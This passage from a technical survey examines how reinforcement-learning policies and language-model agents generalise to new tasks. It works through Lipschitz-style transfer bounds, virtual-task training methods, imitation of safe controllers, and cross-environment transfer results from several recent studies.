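Choosing an embedding also does not automatically give the optimal policy the same smoothness. In the grid, rewards at $c=0.01$ and $c=-0.01$ differ by at most 0.1, so the context loss places the two tasks close together although their best actions are opposite. A designer who knew where the best action reverses could make $L_*$ finite by leaving a gap between positive and negative contexts, but the context loss would pull the two sides back together.

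### When the inferred task is wrong

An encoder's estimate of the hidden parameter is never exact. In *Performance Bounds for Model and Policy Transfer in Hidden-Parameter MDPs*, Fu, Yao and colleagues (2023) study how much an error of at most $\varepsilon$ reduces performance in two kinds of system. In model transfer, the agent feeds its estimate into a learned model of the rewards and transitions, then plans or trains a policy in that model. In policy transfer, it feeds the estimate directly into a policy. Fu, Yao and colleagues assume that the model and the policy are perfect when given the correct parameter, which isolates the effect of the estimation error.

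Their bound for model transfer is $L\varepsilon$, with the same $L=(L_r+\gamma K_VL_p)/(1-\gamma)$ as in the Wasserstein version of the simulation lemma. This is a valid bound on the difference between the optimal values of the true and estimated tasks. The loss from acting on the wrong estimate can be twice as large, as in the two-lever example, so the bound on that loss should be $2L\varepsilon$.

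For policy transfer, suppose rewards change with the action at a rate of at most $B_r$, and next-state distributions at a rate of at most $B_p$. An error of $\varepsilon$ moves the chosen action by at most $L_*\varepsilon$. This changes the immediate reward by at most $B_rL_*\varepsilon$ and the discounted value of the next state by at most $\gamma K_VB_pL_*\varepsilon$. Adding up these losses over all steps gives

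$$\frac{L_*\,(B_r+\gamma K_VB_p)}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon$$

(Fu and colleagues print an extra factor of $\gamma$, but a wrong first action lowers the reward immediately.) With $\gamma=0.9$, $K_P=0.5$ and all the other constants equal to 1, both bounds are about $26\varepsilon$. If $L_*$ is 10, the policy bound rises to $264\varepsilon$ and the model bound stays the same. If actions have little effect, the policy bound is smaller.

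If the estimate is a single value, a perfect policy given that value and a perfect plan for it are both optimal for the estimated task, so they choose the same actions except when there are ties. The $2L\varepsilon$ bound therefore applies to policy transfer too, even if the optimal policy changes abruptly between tasks, and the two bounds don't prove that one method is safer. The assumption that the optimal policy varies smoothly across tasks still matters for learning such a policy, because the learner has to interpolate between the tasks it trained on.

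Fu and colleagues tested the bounds on two families of tasks in which an agent moves a simulated ball to a goal. The hidden parameter was the direction of the goal in one family and the direction of the wind in the other, and the agent had one episode to infer it. They changed the distance to the goal and the length of the ball's steps, and calculated by hand how each change should affect the bounds. When the goal direction is hidden, doubling the distance doubles both bounds, while doubling the step length doubles only the policy bound. Almost all the measured returns moved in the predicted direction.

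In a third experiment, the agent planned by simulating one to seven steps ahead. With wind, an error in the inferred direction grows by a factor of $m$ per step. Over seven steps, raising $m$ from 1.1 to 1.5 makes the bound on the prediction error 3.4 times as large. Returns fell as $m$ rose, and they varied more when the agent planned further ahead.

These experiments test trends, not the size of the loss. The Lipschitz constants apply to the true wind and goal directions, but the encoder's errors are in the units of its own embedding, which nobody measured. Fu and colleagues note that policy transfer often performs better in practice simply because the algorithms that train policies directly are better.

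### Training on tasks that don't exist

A policy may still perform poorly on a task with a good embedding if it has never trained on similar embeddings. *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds virtual tasks to training. It trains the encoder much as ZeUS does, so that distances between embeddings match average differences in rewards and transitions. It then creates virtual tasks by mixing the embeddings of real tasks with random weights that add up to 1. If an embedding changes linearly with a robot's target speed, equal weights on speeds 1 and 3 give a virtual task with speed 2, and weights of $-0.5$ and 1.5 give speed 4.

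A decoder network generates rewards and next states for each virtual task, and the policy trains on them. To keep this generated experience faithful to the task, the method encodes it again and adds a loss that penalises any difference from the embedding that produced it. Another network learns to distinguish real from generated experience, and the decoder trains to generate experience that this network classifies as real.

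The table gives success rates for a robot arm that had to reach a goal, or push an object to one, in a region left out of training. The third column shows results for LDM, an earlier method that also mixes embeddings but generates only rewards.

| Region of the test goals | Kim and colleagues | LDM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, inside the training region | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Reach, outside it | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
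| Push, inside | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Push, outside | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

The advantage is therefore clearest for goals outside the training region. When the robot's mass varied, errors in the generated next states made the agent overestimate its future rewards. The best remedy was to mix 10% of the generated next state with 90% of the real one. This keeps the physics of the virtual tasks close to those of a real training task, so the virtual tasks add much less variety in dynamics than in rewards. Kim and colleagues show that the embeddings vary with speed, mass or goal position, but they again use t-SNE plots and don't measure a Lipschitz constant.

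Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, extend training beyond the known tasks when the learner has only recorded data. Their method, PLATO, pushes each embedding $z$ away from the centre of the training embeddings:

$$z'=z+\alpha\,\sigma\Big(\frac{\rho}{\bar\rho}\Big)^2 n$$

Here $\rho$ is the distance of $z$ from the centre, $\bar\rho$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances, $n$ is the outward direction and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. Because the ratio is squared, doubling an embedding's distance from the centre quadruples the push. Ten decoder networks then simulate two to five steps of the new task, and the policy trains on these steps. Each step has weight $1/(1+\lambda u)$, where $u$ measures how much the ten networks disagree and $\lambda$ sets how strongly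 disagreement reduces the weight.

In all eight families tested, PLATO had a higher average return outside the training range than each of five other methods trained on the same data.

| What varied | PLATO, within range | PLATO, outside | Best of the five, outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant's heading | 617 | 139 | 68 |
| Ant's goal | −215 | −472 | −480 |
| Cheetah's speed | −61 | −179 | −188 |
| Humanoid's heading | 858 | 806 | 687 |
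| Hopper's mass | 584 | 508 | 494 |
| Hopper's friction | 526 | 369 | 366 |
| Walker's mass | 507 | 401 | 366 |
| Walker's friction | 682 | 649 | 454 |

Some of these margins, such as the 3 points for the hopper's friction, are small compared with the variation between seeds. In a separate test with a robot arm, PLATO reached 53% of goals just outside the training region, against 43% for the next best method. For goals almost twice as far out as the training goals, no method succeeded more than 10% of the time.

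The theory assumes that similar tasks have similar embeddings and that a policy's return changes by at most $L_J$ per unit of distance between embeddings. It follows directly that the drop in return from a training task to a new one is at most $L_J$ times the distance between their embeddings. The paper doesn't estimate $L_J$.

Jeong and colleagues tested PLATO's assumption that the embeddings of new tasks lie farther from the centre than those of training tasks. In three of four task families they were 8% to 24% farther out. In the fourth, which varied the walker's mass, they were 13% closer, yet PLATO still did best. In a test designed to break the assumption, the agent trained on distant goals and had to reach nearer ones. Pushing embeddings in random directions worked better in this test than pushing them outwards.

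They also compared each task's distance from the centre with how far an agent without PLATO's extra training fell short of an expert. Across 30 headings for the ant, the rank correlation was $-0.02$, so distance from the centre didn't predict which tasks would be hard. For disagreement between the decoders, the correlation was 0.55. This result is consistent with the Lipschitz bounds, which concern the distance to the nearest training task and set only an upper limit on the loss.

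Removing the caution weight lowered returns in all six families where Jeong and colleagues tried it, but the reason is less clear. On new hopper frictions, the networks' average disagreement was 0.00088, which gives a weight of 0.996 with the $\lambda=5$ used there. A weight so close to 1 hardly changes the training, unless the networks disagree far more on imagined steps.

### When the embedding has to separate opposite tasks

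Mixing embeddings works only if the mixture represents a sensible task. For example, the midpoint between a cart with a normal motor ($b=1$) and one with a reversed motor ($b=-1$) is a cart whose motor does nothing.

The labels for the two motors are arbitrary. If a designer labels them 0 and 0.01, a label change of 0.01 reverses the correct action, and $L_*$ is at least 100 under total variation. An embedding based on behaviour avoids this. With a push of 0.5, the next velocities of the two carts differ by 1, while changing the friction from 0.10 to 0.15 at speed 2 changes the next velocity by only 0.1. The context loss therefore places the two motors far apart, so the policy can change between them without a large $L_*$. This works because the two motors produce very different transitions. It fails in the grid, where the policy flips between two nearly identical tasks.

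The method that Benad and colleagues tested on reversed and swapped motors doesn't train distances between embeddings. Its encoder produces eight numbers, in two groups of four that each add up to 1, so training can't push two embeddings arbitrarily far apart. A second network uses the embedding to generate weights for the policy, the value function and a model that predicts the next state. Only that model's prediction error trains the encoder and the second network. The agent's rewards don't affect them, so the embedding has to reflect how the system moves.

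On new tasks, this method scored 4.6% higher on average than a system that also generates network weights but receives the true context, so having to infer the context doesn't necessarily hurt performance. The study designed its tasks to include the jump, and it measured returns but not the smoothness of the embedding.

The encoder still cannot always identify such tasks. If a cart has been coasting for the whole window, the encoder has no evidence about its motor, and the first push may go the wrong way. That push also reveals the motor's direction, so the agent can correct itself on the next step if it can still recover.

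## Experiments with neural-network policies and language-model agents

A language model that fills in customer records also handles a family of tasks, but nobody can write their rewards and transitions as functions of a context. Researchers therefore use Lipschitz constants more loosely here. Slutzky and colleagues estimate the constants for linear systems, then look for the same pattern of errors in larger networks. Two other studies, one of multi-agent teams and one of robot arms, assume a Lipschitz constant in a proof but never measure it. Studies of language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning mostly omit the constant and test whether agents improve more on tasks that resemble their training tasks.

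### Copying a safe teacher

Slutzky and colleagues train a student network to copy a teacher on some tasks, then test how well it copies the teacher on others. They compare a teacher that only carries out the task with one that also avoids dangerous states or copes with disturbances. They argue that safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way, so it generalises worse even when the student has learned it perfectly on the training tasks.

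Their theory covers linear-quadratic control with a disturbance $w_t$:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Dw_t$$

The cost at each step is $x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t$. Tasks differ only in the matrix $Q$, which penalises deviations of the state from zero. If the disturbances are random with mean zero, the optimal controller is the standard linear-quadratic regulator, $K_{\text{unsafe}}(Q)$. The safe controller, $K_{\text{safe}}(Q)$, is an $H_\infty$ controller, which minimises the cost under the worst disturbances with limited total energy.

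#### The bound and the theorem

Write $\lVert A\rVert$ for the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector, and let $\beta=\lVert B\rVert^2\lVert R^{-1}\rVert$, which is large when control is strong and cheap. Slutzky and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})\le 2\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert B\rVert\,\lVert R^{-1}\rVert\,(1+2\beta)$$

The regulator depends on $Q$ through a matrix that gives the future cost of each state. This matrix is the fixed point of an update, like the optimal values of an MDP. If the influence of the current state fades quickly enough, each update shrinks the difference between any two candidate matrices, so a small change in $Q$ can move the fixed point only a little. The proof requires $\lVert A\rVert<1/(1+\sqrt2(1+\beta))$, a bound that is never more than 0.414.

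The theorem comparing the two controllers also assumes that $A$, $B$ and $D$ are symmetric and commute with each other and with $R$. The system then splits into independent one-dimensional systems when $Q$ has the same axes. With one further mild condition,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}})\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha^3}{2\lVert A\rVert(1+2\beta)}\ \mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$$

$\alpha$ is at most 1, and it equals 1 if a single one-dimensional part has the slowest decay, the strongest control and the smallest control penalty. The theorem guarantees a gap only when the factor on the right exceeds 1. For $\alpha=\beta=1$, the factor is 1.67 at $\lVert A\rVert=0.1$ and 0.67 at $\lVert A\rVert=0.25$, so in the second case the theorem does not rule out that the safe controller has the smaller constant.

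#### A one-dimensional example

We can work out the true gap for the system $x_{t+1}=ax_t+bu_t+w_t$ with cost $qx^2+ru^2$, control $u=-kx$, $0<a<1$ and $b>0$. Suppose first that $q$ is small. Left alone, a state of size 1 costs $q(1+a^2+a^4+\dots)=q/(1-a^2)$ in total. Weighing the cost of a push against what it saves later gives the regulator

$$k\approx\frac{ab}{r(1-a^2)}\,q$$

The worst disturbance for the safe controller is a long, steady push $w$. The state then settles at $w/(1-a+bk)$, and the cost per step is $(q+rk^2)w^2/(1-a+bk)^2$. This is smallest when

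$$k=\frac{b}{r(1-a)}\,q$$

The formula holds until $k$ reaches $a/b$, where the control cancels the old state completely, and $k$ stays constant after that. The regulator changes fastest near $q=0$, so the ratio of the two Lipschitz constants is $1+1/a$, which is always more than 2. At $a=0.25$ and $b=r=1$ the ratio is 5, although the theorem guarantees only 0.67.

The ratio is largest when $a$ is close to zero because the regulator's constant shrinks to zero there, while the safe controller's constant does not become large. When $a$ is small, the current state has little effect on the next one, so the regulator has little to correct. The factor in the theorem is at most $1/(2\lVert A\rVert)$, so it can also be large only when $\lVert A\rVert$ is small.

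The example also shows why a Lipschitz constant is an imperfect measure of difficulty. For small $q$, both values of $k$ are proportional to $q$, so a network could learn either rule equally easily. A related limitation, the most important one that Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge, is that their theory uses the Lipschitz constant as a stand-in for generalisation and relies on earlier literature to connect the two. The interpolation bound $(\hat L+L_*)\,\delta$ doesn't establish this connection, because it only limits how large the error can be.

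To estimate the constants, they sampled 4,800 tasks for each four-dimensional system, computed both controllers and took the largest ratio of controller change to task change over all pairs of tasks. The estimate for the safe controller was consistently higher, even in systems that violated the theorem's conditions. Sampling can only underestimate each constant, so the ratio of the two estimates could be too high or too low.

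#### Errors on new tasks

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, copying the controller | Safe | 1.21 | 1,265.53 |
| | Unsafe | 13.21 | 14.16 |
| Linear system, copying actions | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018.10 |
| | Unsafe | 1.36 | 33.76 |
| Quadcopter | Safe (avoids risks) | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| | Safe (handles risks) | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.81 |
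| Customer records | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| | Unsafe | 15.77 | 16.93 |

For the linear systems and the quadcopter, the error is the squared difference from the teacher's output, divided by the squared size of that output and multiplied by 10,000. An error of 144.69 means that a typical action is off by about 12%. For customer records, the error is the percentage of actions that didn't exactly match the teacher's.

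The linear systems had 10 dimensions. The student that copied the regulator fitted its training tasks less closely than the student that copied the safe controller, yet it did almost as well on new tasks. These systems have $\lVert A\rVert=0.5$, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

The quadcopter had to fly to a target position. Each student, a three-layer network, trained on 30 targets and was tested on 10 others. One safe teacher steered around 25 forbidden cubes, and the other resisted pushes of up to a fifth of the quadcopter's weight. On new targets, their students made about six and eight times the error of the unsafe teacher's student, respectively. With the cubes, one reason may be that the best route jumps from one side of a cube to the other as the target moves. But the teachers were also trained networks, and the safe ones trained for up to 1,000 rounds, compared with 200 for the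 unsafe one, so some of the difference could come from how the teachers learned. The errors measure how closely each student copied its teacher, not how often the quadcopter crashed.

In the customer-records experiment, a small language model, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, learned to copy GPT-5.2 in a simulated web browser. It trained on 24 types of task, such as creating an account with a given name and email address, and was tested on six others. The safe teacher followed seven rules. For example, it had to warn the user before saving personal data or entering a phone number with the wrong number of digits. The student had to infer these rules from the demonstrations.

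The safe demonstrations contained 2,673 actions, compared with 2,349 for the same jobs without the rules. If the extra actions (12% of the safe total) are warnings, and the student got every warning wrong on new tasks but did everything else as well as the unsafe student, its error would be about 27%. The measured error was 25.94%, so the student may have learned to do the new tasks but not when to give warnings. However, a correct warning in different words also counts as an error.

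Slutzky and colleagues did not estimate Lipschitz constants for the quadcopter or the language model. They note that they studied only imitation, so agents that learn safety by trial and error could behave differently. Their theory covers disturbances but not forbidden states, varies only $Q$, and assumes the student has learned the training tasks perfectly.

### More tasks, more data or a larger model

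Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to control teams of agents from recorded data. A sequence model chooses the agents' actions one after another, much as a language model chooses words, so each choice can depend on the earlier ones. Their bound on the transfer loss for a new task $z$ is

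$$\varepsilon_{\text{train}}+2L\min_i d(z_i,z)$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ is the policy's largest shortfall on any training task $z_i$. This is the bound $2Ld+\varepsilon$ for reusing a policy, with the nearest training task as the source. The size of the model affects only $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$. A larger model can lower the bound by learning the training tasks better, but only different training tasks can reduce the distance.

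Hidaoui and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between tasks as the largest difference in reward plus $\gamma R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the total variation between transitions. With this distance, the simulation lemma gives $L=1/(1-\gamma)$ for every task family, so abrupt changes increase the distance between tasks without increasing $L$. Their warning that the smoothness assumption may fail when tasks differ abruptly therefore does not apply to this distance.

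The bound is then often vacuous. In Connector, one of the test environments, agents draw paths across grids of different sizes. A move that hits the edge of a small grid would succeed on a larger one, so the total variation between their transitions reaches 1. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $R_{\max}=1$, the distance between the tasks is at least 9 and the bound is at least 180, although no policy can lose more than 10.

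In practice, the experiments measured distance using simple descriptions of the tasks, such as the numbers of robots and shelves in a warehouse. Coverage by this measure improved as training tasks were added. This was to be expected, because adding a training task can't increase the distance from any task to its nearest training task.

In experiments with up to 5, 8 or 10 training tasks, depending on the environment, the best average return on new tasks in the warehouse was 5.4 times that of single-task training. The ratio was 3.2 in a combat game, 2.9 in Connector and 1.3 in a food-collecting game. Adding tasks also added data, so a separate warehouse experiment increased the data while keeping the tasks fixed. Performance improved on the training tasks but levelled off on new ones, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the variety of tasks.

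In the warehouse environment, training on more tasks worsened performance on the training tasks but improved it on new ones. In terms of the bound, the smaller distance to the nearest training task more than offset the larger $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$. Increasing the model from 116,000 to 6.2 million parameters improved performance on both training and new tasks. In the three easier environments, performance stopped improving at much smaller model sizes.

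### Spending a fixed number of demonstrations

More variety isn't always better when data are scarce. Suppose a robot arm has to stack a block that can start anywhere on a table, and there is time for only 100 demonstrations. The demonstrator could use 100 different starting positions or repeat a few positions many times. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Diversity Trap in Robotic Manipulation via Anchor-Centric Adaptation*, bound the policy's error by

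$$C\sigma\sqrt{\frac{K}{N}}+Lc\,K^{-1/d}$$

for $N$ demonstrations spread evenly over $K$ positions in a $d$-dimensional space. Here $\sigma$ is the noise in the demonstrations, and $C$ and $c$ are constants. The first term is the error in learning what to do at each demonstrated position, which shrinks with repetition. The second comes from using the nearest demonstrated position in place of the actual one. $L$ limits how fast the correct behaviour changes with position, as in the policy assumption.

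For a flat table, $d=2$. If $C\sigma=Lc=1$ and $N=100$, the bound is 1.1 for one position, 0.63 for 10 and 1.1 for 100. The number of positions that minimizes the bound grows as $\sqrt N$, so with 400 demonstrations it would be 20.

This argument assumes that the predictor uses only the nearest position. A learner with 100 different positions could instead average the 10 nearest demonstrations, which would reduce the noise about as much as repeating one position 10 times. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor is idealised and that real networks may interpolate more smoothly.

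In their robot experiments, however, repeating demonstrations worked better. Their method repeats demonstrations at six positions, called anchors, then collects the remaining demonstrations where the policy's predictions differ most from a demonstrator's actions. They compared it on four tasks with ordinary training on demonstrations that each had a different starting position.

| Demonstrations | All different positions | Anchors plus selected positions |
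|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.8% | 46.3% |
| 100 | 31.7% | 72.5% |
| 150 | 52.9% | 83.8% |

Repeating demonstrations at the same positions accounted for much of the gain. With all 100 demonstrations at the six anchors, the robot succeeded 55.0% of the time over the largest test region, compared with 12.5% when every position was different. At every budget, success rose and then fell as the number of anchors increased to 12. This matches the shape of the bound, but Chen and colleagues did not estimate $L$ or $\sigma$, so they couldn't check whether the peak was where the formula predicts.

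The results for multi-agent teams don't contradict this, because those datasets contained many episodes of every task. Noise within a task therefore mattered less, and the distance to new tasks mattered more. The robot, by contrast, had only one demonstration per position when all the positions were different.

### Measuring distance from camera images

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether transfer between robot tasks falls with distance in *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*. They kept a pretrained robot policy fixed and used reinforcement learning to train a smaller network, an editor, to correct the policy's actions. Editors trained on 112 tasks raised success on 18 others from 23.3% to between 50.0% and 57.6%, depending on how they were trained. The pretrained policy had already seen the 18 tasks, so they were new only to the editor. The policy also did better without an editor,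 at 41.2%, when it executed eight actions at a time, as designed, instead of five.

An editor trained on only two tasks succeeded 93.5% of the time on those tasks but 1.0% of the time on the 18 others, far below the policy it was supposed to improve. Huang and colleagues converted camera images into feature vectors and measured the distance from each new situation to the nearest training example. Broader training reduced this distance from 0.326 to 0.159.

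They also trained editors on 16 tasks and tested them on 96 others. The benefit fell with distance when training penalised large corrections, but had no clear relationship with distance when training set a hard limit on corrections instead. This may be because the editor with a hard limit made much the same correction everywhere. In the 112-task version, replacing its corrections with their average lowered success by only 3.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

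Sharing a scene with a training task is a cruder measure of closeness, and it gave inconsistent results. With 112 training tasks, two of the three editors rescued many more failed attempts in scenes that also appeared in training. On the 96 tasks, sharing a scene made a difference of at most 3.5 points.

### Do language-model agents improve more on nearby tasks?

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments (online shopping, question answering with a search engine, a crafting game, household chores and a grid world) and tested them in all five. In the training environment, success rose by an average of 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger, but it rose by only about 3 points in the other environments. Within an environment, training transferred well between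 easy and hard tasks. For example, training the larger model on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

Xi and colleagues explained the results by what the environments have in common, such as the need to search, but didn't calculate a distance between them. Transfer depended on direction, as it did with the traffic signals. Training on question answering raised the larger model's shopping score by 18 points, but training on shopping raised its question-answering score by only 2. Training in the grid world lowered the shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and the agent had apparently come to rely on the list.

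*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (August 2026) also found the most transfer between similar environments. The study trained a 4-billion-parameter model in each of six environments that involve social interaction. The two largest gains outside the training environment were between two price-negotiation environments. Training on one raised the score on the other from 0.174 to 0.491, and training in the opposite direction raised the score from 0.318 to 0.502. Here too, the researchers judged similarity by the structure of the interaction.

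But environments that look alike don't always transfer well. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared training on household chores, laboratory experiments, shopping and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The chores and the experiments both involve finding and handling objects, yet training on chores reduced success on the experiments from 18.0% to 10.0%, while training on Sokoban reduced it only to 13.0%.

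Training best preserved performance in other environments when the training environment had long state descriptions and required many steps. These are properties of the training environment alone, not distances between environments. In Zhou and colleagues' model, which separates policy quality from mismatch, they would affect policy quality. Liu and colleagues studied only four environments and call the pattern indicative rather than conclusive. They tested part of it directly by adding irrelevant text to the states during training. This improved average success in the other environments in all six comparisons, by a relative 6% to 43%.

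*RISED* (2026) uses more explicit measures of closeness. It trains an agent only on shopping, then compares the agent's gains in other environments with two measures of how similar those environments are to shopping. One compares profiles based on rubrics, or written criteria, and the other compares the directions in which training would change the model's parameters. The second resembles Stamouli and colleagues' comparison of cost gradients for linear systems. Both depend on the current policy, so the distance between two environments can change during training.

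Even an accurate measure of similarity may not predict whether training helps. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses a simplified language model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training on one prompt affects the choice of strategy on another in proportion to how much their features overlap. In the limit of a very weak penalty for departing from the original model, training leaves a set $S$ of surviving strategies and keeps the original model's relative preferences among them. If $M$ is the set of strategies that work on the new prompt and $\pi_0$ is the original model, the probability of picking a valid strategy is

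$$\frac{\pi_0(S\cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

Suppose the original model picks strategies A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only B works on the new prompt. If training eliminates C, the probability of picking B rises to 0.375, but if training leaves only A, it falls to zero. A large overlap makes this harm more likely because the preference for A carries over to the new prompt.
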